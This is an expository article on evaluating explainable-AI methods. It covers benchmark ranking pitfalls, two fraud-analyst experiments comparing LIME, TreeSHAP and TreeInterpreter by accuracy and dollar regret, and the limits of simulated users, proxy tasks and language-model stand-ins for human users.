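Suppose engineers use three explanation methods, P, Q and R, to look for faulty models among 20 image classifiers and 20 classifiers of tabular data. Half the models in each group are faulty, so guessing would get about 10 right. The engineers get these numbers right:

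| Method | Images | Tables | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 2 |
| Q | 9 | 18 | 13.5 | 2 |
| R | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2 |

Method R has the highest average, although it is best in neither setting. A team that works only with images would identify four more models correctly with P than with R, and a team that works only with tables would do the same with Q. The average also doesn't show that P and Q do no better than guessing outside their own settings.

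R could still be a sensible choice for a team that must use one method for both kinds of data, but only if its models are split fairly evenly between the two. If more than about 56% of the models are image classifiers, P gets more right overall, and if more than about 56% use tables, Q does.

The designers of a benchmark choose its mix of test cases, often for practical reasons. Of the 26 test cases that Duan and colleagues pooled, ten use satellite pictures, six use photographs of food, six use ImageNet and four use photographs of places. Nothing suggests that developers work with these kinds of image in those proportions. The same methods might have ranked differently on a different selection.

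Averaging ranks instead of scores creates another problem, because adding a method can change how the others rank against each other. In the example, all three methods have an average rank of 2. Adding a slightly worse copy of P, which gets 17 right on images and 8 on tables, leaves P first on images and third on tables, so its average rank stays at 2. But the copy pushes Q from third to fourth on images and R from second to third, so both now average 2.5. P now has the best average rank, even though no method has improved.

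Large benchmarks often include several closely related methods. Klein and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT received very similar ranks across LATEC, and the benchmark also includes three class activation maps and three attention methods. Adding another method to such a family can lower the ranks of other methods on the metrics where the family does well. A developer choosing between two methods should therefore compare their scores in the relevant setting rather than their average ranks among all 17 methods.

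## What happened when the same fraud analysts tested the same methods twice?

An automatic benchmark can't show whether an explanation helps anyone do their job. Two experiments on payment fraud tested this directly, using the same three professional analysts, the same online retailer and the same three explanation methods. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the original experiment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat under more realistic conditions and reports a "drastically different conclusion". On the main question, though, neither experiment found that explanations led to significantly more correct decisions than the model's score alone.

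The three methods were LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the branches that use it.

### The 2021 experiment

The retailer already used a random forest to score payments for fraud risk. The system approved or declined the clear cases automatically, and analysts reviewed payments with intermediate scores. Jesus and colleagues used only these uncertain cases and selected them so that about half were fraudulent.

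The analysts first judged 200 transactions from the data alone, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. They then judged another 200 with the data and the model's score. Finally, they judged 300 for each explanation method, with the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. All three methods used this format so that the analysts would not favour one for its appearance.

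| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Legitimate sales blocked (%) | Seconds per decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 | 0.15 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 | 0.53 |

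The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the analysts always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It covers only the transactions that all three analysts judged, about an eighth of the total.

Of the three explanation methods, SHAP had the highest accuracy, TreeInterpreter was the fastest, and LIME produced the most agreement and the fewest blocked sales. The analysts were least likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster, which is consistent with the measured times. They rated TreeInterpreter most favourably for usefulness, although it had the lowest accuracy.

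With the score alone, the analysts were about as accurate as a coin flip. Their accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with explanations, but the paper's results table shows that no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the earlier result as a statistically significant increase in accuracy, which contradicts that table.

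The gain with SHAP is borderline. Tested on its own, it has a p-value of about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.10 that Jesus and colleagues used. Correcting for the comparison of three methods raises the p-value to about 0.17. They chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 to 9 points.

Accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when the analysts saw the score, and this difference did pass the threshold, with a p-value of 0.08. But part of the fall came from a difference in how much fraud each condition contained. The reported error rates imply that about 46% of the data-only transactions were fraudulent, compared with 53% of the score-only ones. The analysts approved at least three-quarters of the transactions in both conditions, so they looked more accurate on the sample with less fraud. If half the transactions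 in each condition had been fraudulent, the gap would have been about 7 points instead of 11.

### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a test of an explanation method's usefulness in practice needs four elements:

- the real task, with a measure of success that reflects the organisation's goals;
- real data from the place where people will use the method;
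- real users, who do the task for a living;
- a sound inference strategy, meaning enough cases, suitable control conditions and an analysis that takes account of uncertainty.

These requirements are stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded level, which requires real users and a real task. A study can meet the first three but not the fourth. For example, in a 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used historical surgical data to predict which patients would run short of oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. But the trial did not test the predictions alone, so they might account for all of the improvement.

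The 2021 fraud experiment included that condition and used real analysts. It differed from real use mainly in its fraud rate, which is about 15% among the transactions analysts normally review, and in measuring success by accuracy. Accuracy gives a $10 transaction the same weight as a $1,000 one, and a wrongly blocked sale the same weight as a missed fraud.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

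regret = 1 − realised revenue ÷ possible revenue

Revenue here includes the customer's expected future spending, which the researchers put at three times the current purchase. An approved legitimate sale therefore counts as 4 times its value. If an analyst blocks the sale, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing it and a 10% chance of losing the customer. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the sale. A blocked fraud brings in nothing and costs nothing. A missed fraud costs 3 times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The formula then becomes:

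regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate sales + 3 × value of missed frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

Suppose an analyst blocks a legitimate sale of $100 and approves a fraud of $100. Blocking the sale loses $80 and approving the fraud loses $300. The possible revenue is $400, all of it from the legitimate sale, so the regret for these two transactions is 380 ÷ 400, or 95%.

The published formula has a sign error. It adds a fraud cost, α, to the losses but sets α to −3, so a missed fraud would count as a gain of $300 and the regret in this example would be −55%. The paper's results make sense only if α is +3. The paper reports a regret of 8.9% in the score-only condition. If every transaction had the same value, the error rates in that condition would give a regret of about 9% with +3 and about −4% with −3.

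Analysts with the same accuracy can have very different regret. Suppose three of 20 transactions, each worth $100, are fraudulent. An analyst who wrongly blocks two legitimate sales and one who misses two frauds both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first has a regret of 2.4% and the second 8.8%. Approving everything gives an accuracy of 85% and a regret of 13.2%.

The best decision also depends on which measure is used. An analyst maximises accuracy by blocking transactions that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, but minimises regret by blocking any with a probability of fraud above about 21%. At that probability, the expected loss from approving a transaction (3 × 0.21) about equals the expected loss from blocking it (0.8 × 0.79).

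The researchers chose the numbers in the formula after the experiment, based on the data and conversations with the analysts. Their conclusions held when they varied these numbers, so the result did not depend on this choice.

### The 2022 experiment

The analysts returned to judge 500 new transactions in each condition, with fraud at its usual rate of 15%. As in their normal work, they could now escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed the colleague would always decide correctly but take ten minutes.

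They also added two sets of explanations as null baselines. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Regret (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
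| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster on average. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, since each one added ten minutes. Accuracy also rose significantly, but regret hardly changed. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales but caught about the same share of frauds, which count for much more in the regret formula.

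None of the three explanation methods had lower regret than the score alone, or even than random features. The differences in regret, accuracy and escalation were not significant. The results therefore don't support the claim that any of the methods can do the task in this setting. TreeSHAP had the lowest regret of the three, so a ranking without the null baselines would have put it first.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the experiment but also the highest regret, so choosing a method by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the worst one by the retailer's own measure. With LIME, the analysts blocked only 8% of legitimate sales but caught 38.7% of frauds, compared with 49.3% for the score alone.

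Explanations also slowed the analysts down, by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. Both slowdowns were significant, even after the researchers adjusted for transaction value and differences between analysts. The slowdown with LIME was about 6 seconds and not significant.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data alone and 24% with the score, and explanations added more than 10 percentage points. Confidence dropped back to about the score-only level when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so the analysts apparently noticed whether the content made sense, but they didn't decide any better when it did. Measuring only confidence would have made all three methods look helpful.

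In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and a screen that directed them to the relevant information to save time. A different presentation of the same scores might therefore have worked better, but neither experiment tested one.

### Why the conclusions differed

The change of measure explains less than one might expect, because Amarasinghe and colleagues also reported accuracy, and explanations did not significantly improve that either. The fraud rate had a larger effect, because analysts who approve most transactions are right more often when most transactions are legitimate.

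The middle column below shows the 2021 accuracies recalculated for a fraud rate of 15%, assuming that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate sales.

| What the analysts saw | 2021, as reported (%) | 2021, at 15% fraud (%) | 2022, as reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 72.1 | 82.2 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 79.5 | 81.9 |
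| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |

After the recalculation, data alone no longer beats the explanation methods, and LIME overtakes SHAP. The three methods are in the same order as in 2022, although the gaps between them are too small to mean much. A different fraud rate can change which option appears best, even if the analysts behave exactly the same.

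The score-only condition is the exception. Its recalculated accuracy is still 10 points below the 2022 figure, and it is the baseline for judging whether explanations help. In 2021, explanations seemed useful mainly because the analysts did so badly with the score alone. In 2022, the analysts caught about twice the share of frauds with the score alone and blocked fewer legitimate sales, so explanations no longer seemed to help.

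Several changes could have caused this improvement:

- **The fraud rate may have changed the analysts' behaviour.** Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect tends to be stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people become readier to report a target. The fraud analysts received no feedback during the 2022 experiment and caught more fraud when it was rarer, which fits the second pattern. But judging a payment record is not much like searching an image, so this is only an analogy.
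- **Escalation removed some of the hardest cases.** In 2021 the analysts had to guess. However, they escalated only 2.2% of transactions in the score-only condition, too few to account for most of the change.
- **The analysts had more practice.** By 2022 they had already taken part in one experiment with the same model and the same kinds of explanation.
- **Luck may have played a part.** The 2021 score-only condition had only about 100 frauds, of which the analysts caught 26.

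Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these conditions at once, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two experiments. Their general warning that seemingly minor design choices can change a conclusion about usefulness is well supported. To find out which choice mattered most, researchers would have to vary one at a time, such as only the fraud rate or only the option to escalate.

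### How much three analysts can show

Three analysts are a small sample, though they were all the analysts the retailer had available for this work. The researchers could not assign different analysts to different conditions, so they assigned transactions to conditions at random and had every analyst go through the conditions in the same order. The data condition came first, then the score, then the explanation methods, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the random and irrelevant explanations.

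The effect of each condition therefore can't be separated from any effect of practice or tiredness. Practice may explain part of the time the analysts saved with the score. It can't explain why they then slowed down with explanations, but the unfamiliar display might, especially for TreeSHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time the random ones appeared.

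Each condition also used different transactions, and some sets appear to have been harder. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reused the data, mainly to test simulated users, in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They calculated that the fraud model's regret on its own was 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter transactions, 10.9% on the TreeSHAP ones and 16.4% on the LIME ones. On the same transactions, the analysts did better than the model by 0.2 points with TreeInterpreter, 1.2 with TreeSHAP and 4.8 with LIME. This comparison moves LIME from last place to first. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that LIME was the best, but they are a good reason not to call it the worst.

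The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the methods are equal or useless. Martin and colleagues' 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret are 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. The first two intervals together suggest that TreeSHAP might have lowered regret by as much as 2.4 points or raised it by as much as 3.4. Regret with the score alone was about 9%, so a reduction of 2.4 points would save roughly a quarter of the lost revenue, which few retailers would consider negligible.

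To conclude that a method makes no meaningful difference, researchers must first decide which differences are too small to matter. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference then has to lie inside that range. If the retailer cared about a change of one point in regret, the interval for TreeSHAP would be far too wide to tell whether the method makes a meaningful difference.

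It also doesn't help much that both experiments failed to find a significant gain in correctness. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that two studies can nearly always "agree" in this way if they are small enough. They re-examined 15 supposed null results from a large project that repeated cancer experiments. The project counted 11 of the 15 repeats as successes because neither study found a significant effect. Only four pairs passed a test of whether the effect was negligible, even with a generous definition of negligible.

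The evidence that the explanations slowed analysts down is stronger than the evidence that they gave no benefit, because the slowdown was significant for two of the three methods. A retailer that already shows its analysts a risk score would have little reason to add these explanations in this format, since they would probably slow the analysts down and nobody has demonstrated a benefit.

### Judging a transaction and debugging a model

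The end users in the fraud experiments want to know whether a transaction is fraudulent, but an explanation of the score shows why the model rated it as risky. Experienced analysts can already see the full record, including the address and purchase history, so they may learn little from a list of six of its features. A developer debugging the model, however, needs to know what the model relies on.

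The same output could therefore annoy an analyst and help a developer. In the 2021 experiment, one feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, and LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this repetition is why the analysts liked LIME least. But if the repeated feature were something like the patient ID in the earlier medical example, a developer would want to see it at the top of every list.

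The repetition might also be an artefact of LIME. Only about a quarter of the features in a typical LIME explanation also appeared in TreeInterpreter's explanation of the same transaction, and even SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only about half. A developer would therefore investigate different parts of the model depending on the method. Neither experiment tested which explanations reflected what the model computed, and neither gave the analysts a model with a known fault to find, so the results can't show whether LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter would help a developer debug the fraud model, or which would help most.

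## Do simulated users and proxy scores show which method will help real users?

Tests without the intended users can help researchers decide which explanation methods to put through a full trial. They are much less reliable for choosing between methods with similar scores, and some of these tests would fail to detect a harmful method.

Researchers use substitutes because full trials are expensive and experts are few. The second fraud experiment used 500 transactions in each of seven conditions but did not detect a difference between the three explanation methods. Chen and Talwalkar write in a blog post about that project that the analysts had to take time from their daily work to participate. A substitute may replace the users, the task or the measure of success, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's two lower levels of evaluation.

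To support a superiority claim, a substitute has to rank the methods in the same order as the intended users' results would, but it doesn't have to predict how large the differences are. To support a capability claim, it must also rank the null baseline correctly against the methods. Suppose a substitute scores three methods at 90, 80 and 70, and no explanation at 60. Engineers then identify 14, 12 and 9 models correctly with the three methods, and 10 without an explanation. The substitute ranked the three methods correctly, but it wrongly scored the third above no explanation.

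A single match between a substitute and real users is weak evidence. A substitute that ranked three methods at random would get the whole order right one time in six and pick the best method one time in three.

### Training a program to play the user

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a substitute called SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. A machine-learning model plays the user, in three steps:

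1. Build a set of questions with known answers. Each question contains everything a person in the study would see, such as a row of a table and its SHAP scores.
2. Train a simulated user to predict the answers. Each explanation method gets its own simulated user, and another one learns without explanations.
3. Test the simulated users on new questions. Higher accuracy means that the information they received was more useful for answering.

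Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. In forward simulation, the user predicts a model's output for a given case. In counterfactual reasoning, the user says whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In debugging, the user decides whether a model's training data contained a fault. In the faulty data, 10% of the people with incomes above $50,000 had their age replaced by the average, 38, which imitated a common way of filling in missing values.

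The human results for forward simulation came from an earlier experiment by other researchers. For each of the other tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

| Task | Information | Simulated user's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
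| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | No explanation | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Debugging | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule that almost guarantees it. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a user can read each feature's contribution directly.

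The large gaps between methods with simulated users also appeared with real people. LIME was far ahead on counterfactual reasoning for both kinds of user, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on debugging. These differences were statistically significant among the online workers. The methods also ranked in the same order on forward simulation, but the margins of error for people were 7 to 9 points, so that match could be partly luck.

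The small gaps in the simulated users' results did not carry over to people. On counterfactual reasoning, the simulated users ranked SHAP second, GAM third and no explanation last, while people ranked them in the opposite order. None of the differences between these three was significant in the human results, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps between simulated users. Their method is therefore better for shortlisting explanation methods than for choosing the best one.

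The best method also depended on the task. LIME ranked first on counterfactual reasoning but was well behind SHAP on debugging. LIME's lead on counterfactual reasoning fits the theorem that complete and linear methods such as SHAP can fail on questions about small changes.

People may even have done worse with SHAP than by guessing. The 95% confidence interval for their average accuracy on counterfactual reasoning was 35.3% to 47.5%, which is below 50%. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common as answers, many workers probably took a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

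SimEvals would tend to miss this kind of harm. A simulated user is trained on the correct answers, so it can learn to ignore a misleading score or interpret it in reverse. Extra information should rarely lower its accuracy by much. But a misleading score can lower the accuracy of a person who takes it at face value.

The debugging result is good evidence that SHAP can help lay users detect this fault, since they did much better with SHAP than with the predictions alone. But it doesn't show that SHAP is the best tool for finding it. The fault gives a tenth of the high earners an age of exactly 38, and a bar chart of their ages might well reveal that without any model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may find such faults, but they didn't test any.

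### Why people use less than an explanation contains

With SHAP, the simulated user found the data fault every time and people found it about two-thirds of the time. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate three quantities that help to describe this gap:

- the best performance that anyone could reach with the explanation;
- the part of that potential that people don't already achieve without it;
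- the actual effect of giving people the explanation.

The three quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a method's first score happens to end in an odd digit whenever a model is faulty. A program trained on enough examples would sort every model correctly, but engineers would never notice the pattern, so the first quantity would be at its maximum and the third would be zero. The second would be zero for a fault that engineers always catch without the explanation, however clearly the explanation showed it.

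SimEvals estimate only the first quantity, and that estimate can be too low. Martin and colleagues note that the chosen type of machine-learning model may miss information that is there. People also have knowledge that no simulated user learned from its training questions. For instance, an engineer knows that a hospital tag has no medical meaning.

Practice explains only part of the gap. The simulated users in the first two tasks learned from up to 1,000 questions, while workers in the second task practised on 15. But with LIME, a simulated user reached 92.9% accuracy on counterfactual reasoning after only four examples. The workers' accuracy with LIME varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many workers figured out how to use the scores but others never did.

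Martin and colleagues ran the first SimEvals on a real professional task, the fraud reviews. They trained random forests on 1,000 transactions per condition and tested them on 500 others, using the same regret measure as in the experiment with analysts.

| Information | Simulated analysts' regret (%) | Real analysts' regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1 | 9.7 |
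| Score alone | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 11.6 |

Lower regret is better, so TreeInterpreter ranked first for the simulated analysts and third for the real ones. No explanation method was significantly better than the score alone in either column. Martin and colleagues count this as a match and as initial evidence for SimEvals. But agreement between two small null results is weak evidence, and the rankings may partly reflect the different transactions in each condition.

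Martin and colleagues also tested whether a simulated analyst could predict the real analysts' decisions on individual transactions. It did no better than the fraud model's score alone, so its mistakes were not noticeably more like an analyst's than the fraud model's were.

SimEvals can still suggest designs worth testing. When Martin and colleagues hid the transaction record, leaving only the score and the explanation, regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose with LIME (from 10.3% to 15.2%). Analysts might therefore work faster by reading only TreeInterpreter's six features instead of all 112. It would take another trial with analysts to find out whether they could work this way, or would want to.

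### When people do an easier task

Human participants can also be poor substitutes for real users if they do the wrong task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an influential early demonstration in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed online workers photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. They made the AI wrong a quarter of the time.

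One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and both types of explanation.

| Result | Similar meals (%) | Ingredient lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62 | 38 |
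| Proxy task: accuracy | 64 | 64 |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37 | 63 |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

The preference reversed between the tasks. Accuracy was tied on the proxy task, but on the real task it differed by 15 points when the AI was wrong and people most needed to notice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

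They attribute this to mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skim it and accept the advice. A smaller study supports this. Its 11 participants did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task.

The experiment is sometimes a better argument against asking people what they prefer than against proxy tasks in general. People preferred similar meals in the proxy task and ingredient lists in the real task, but similar meals helped more when the AI was wrong. Which explanation leads to more correct answers overall also depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table were exact, similar meals would be better with an AI that is right less than about 83% of the time, and ingredient lists would be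 better with a more accurate one.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and performance. Online workers learned two chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. One group read useful explanations, such as that a pawn move attacked the king and rook together. A second read empty ones, such as that the move was "the most advantageous", and a third got no explanation. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. On later puzzles without help, scores for speed and accuracy averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none.

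Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, so a researcher could conclude that the useful ones worked only if the baseline was empty explanations rather than no explanation. Empty explanations are a good control for the effect of merely having something to read, but a developer deciding whether to add explanations also needs to know how people do without any.

People can also find explanations helpful when the explanations make their decisions worse. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment in which people matched submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from explanation methods found them helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. The researchers also tried highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, without explaining the model. People did better with these highlights than with the explanations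 or with no highlights.

### What a preference survey measures

Stefanowski reports that the 148 people surveyed about explanations of animal photographs saw up to six unlabelled explanations per photograph and could choose up to two as the best. Of the three methods, ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with typical parts it learned in training, ACE groups image patches into concepts, and RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

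ProtoPNet won overall, but ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant. Experience with XAI was the only personal characteristic that significantly affected people's preferences, so a developer who surveyed only colleagues could choose a method that lay users like less.

The survey also asked which parts of each animal should matter for recognising it, and people tended to choose explanations that highlighted those parts. People who expected an elephant's trunk to matter tended to favour ACE, and those who expected the stripes of tigers and zebras to matter tended to favour ProtoPNet.

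In debugging, that habit could lead people to commit the "true explanation" fallacy. For example, they might give a low rating to a faithful explanation that showed a model recognising tigers by the surrounding grass.

### Eight versions of SHAP

The most extensive recent comparison of proxy scores with human results covers a single family of methods. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ only in what replaces an absent feature. They trained networks to estimate the scores for every version in the same way, so that software differences would not affect the comparison.

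Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. The cases came from real financial transactions and four public datasets on topics such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of feature scores and a short verbal summary, or a version without an explanation. They decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

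The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for differences between cases and people. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
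| Any value in its range, at random | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from a random real case | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values from several unrelated real cases | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar real cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from real cases with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

People found the versions with the best proxy scores confusing. Filling in zeros did best on a deletion test, which here measured how quickly the model became uncertain. But people rated this version the least clear, and their median review took about 16% longer with it than without an explanation. The last version in the table did best on three other proxies: how few features account for most of the score, how much explanations differ between cases with different predictions, and how quickly the model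 regains certainty as features return. People rated it the second least clear. The version people found clearest, which draws values from several unrelated cases, did not do best on any of these measures.

No version changed accuracy significantly, but three clearly raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The risk is plausible, although higher confidence doesn't show that people followed bad advice more often. Their summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, since one version had an odds ratio of only 1.02.

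They conclude that proxies predict neither how people perceive explanations nor how useful those explanations are. The evidence is stronger for perception. They tested case by case whether proxy scores predicted human results for clarity and confidence, and found no positive link. They could hardly have run the same test for accuracy, because they had found no reliable differences in accuracy to predict.

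Real differences could still exist. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without explanations could be right anywhere from about 66% to 80% of the time with them, a range wide enough to matter a great deal to a fraud team.

None of the participants had to find a fault in a model, so the audit doesn't test proxies for debugging. Faithfulness scores might be more relevant for that task.

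Experts seem to value faithfulness most when an explanation is used to improve a model, which includes debugging it. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asked 35 XAI experts to rate 12 qualities of an explanation for six uses. For improving a model, they rated faithfulness 4.61 out of 5 and interactivity only 3.33. For supporting a decision, they rated interactivity highest, at 4.29. A parallel survey asked 32 people with investment experience about the five uses other than improving a model. The experts' priorities depended significantly on the use, but not on the application, such as hiring or medical diagnosis.

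Liao and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should design a proxy task around the qualities that matter for the intended use. For example, someone relying on an AI's advice needs to know when that advice is likely to be wrong, and predicting the AI's answers doesn't test that. Their recommendation is sensible, but the surveys recorded opinions about what should help. Experts also ranked stability second in importance for improving a model, although it can conflict with faithfulness.

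### Language models as users

A language model can read an explanation without special training, so it seems a more natural stand-in for a person than a SimEvals program. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model as the stand-in to compare two kinds of explanation for three small language models that answer questions about a passage. Attributions identify the parts of the passage that most influenced an answer, and the study turned these into sentences. Rationales are explanations that the small models write for their own answers.

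The stand-in, GPT-5-mini, received the model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this 1,204 times for each model, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models (points) |
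|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

How much an attribution helped depended heavily on how it was presented. Quoting the most influential sentence helped much more than listing the most influential words, and making the text more fluent did not make it more useful. A benchmark that tested attributions in only one of these forms could rank them close to the top or at the bottom, depending on the form.

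Much of the gain from written reasoning probably had little to do with the particular model. Reasoning from one of the models, Llama, added 24.0 points when the stand-in predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. The stand-in then correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for the Eastern office. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that useful fact. An engineer looking for a fault specific to Llama would need the part of the explanation that helps predict Llama's answers but not the other models'.

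A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, gave broadly the same ranking for Llama's explanations. But when Hong and Roth trained small "student" models on the explanations, only the written reasoning consistently helped. So sentence attributions can look useful with one simulated user and unreliable with another. Hong and Roth don't settle how closely either one resembles a human reader.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test much closer to debugging. In its benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model would act as a coder and be given a broken reinforcement-learning agent, a program that has learned to act by collecting rewards. The model could use an explanation method any number of times to diagnose the fault, and would then repair the agent. The paper presents a design and hypotheses but no results.

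The planned faults are realistic but controlled. In one, an agent in a treasure hunt can't distinguish large rewards from small ones because the training code caps them. In another, a sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high. In a third, an agent that learned to control traffic lights in quiet periods has to cope with rush hour.

The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

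repair score = (repaired − broken) ÷ (healthy − broken)

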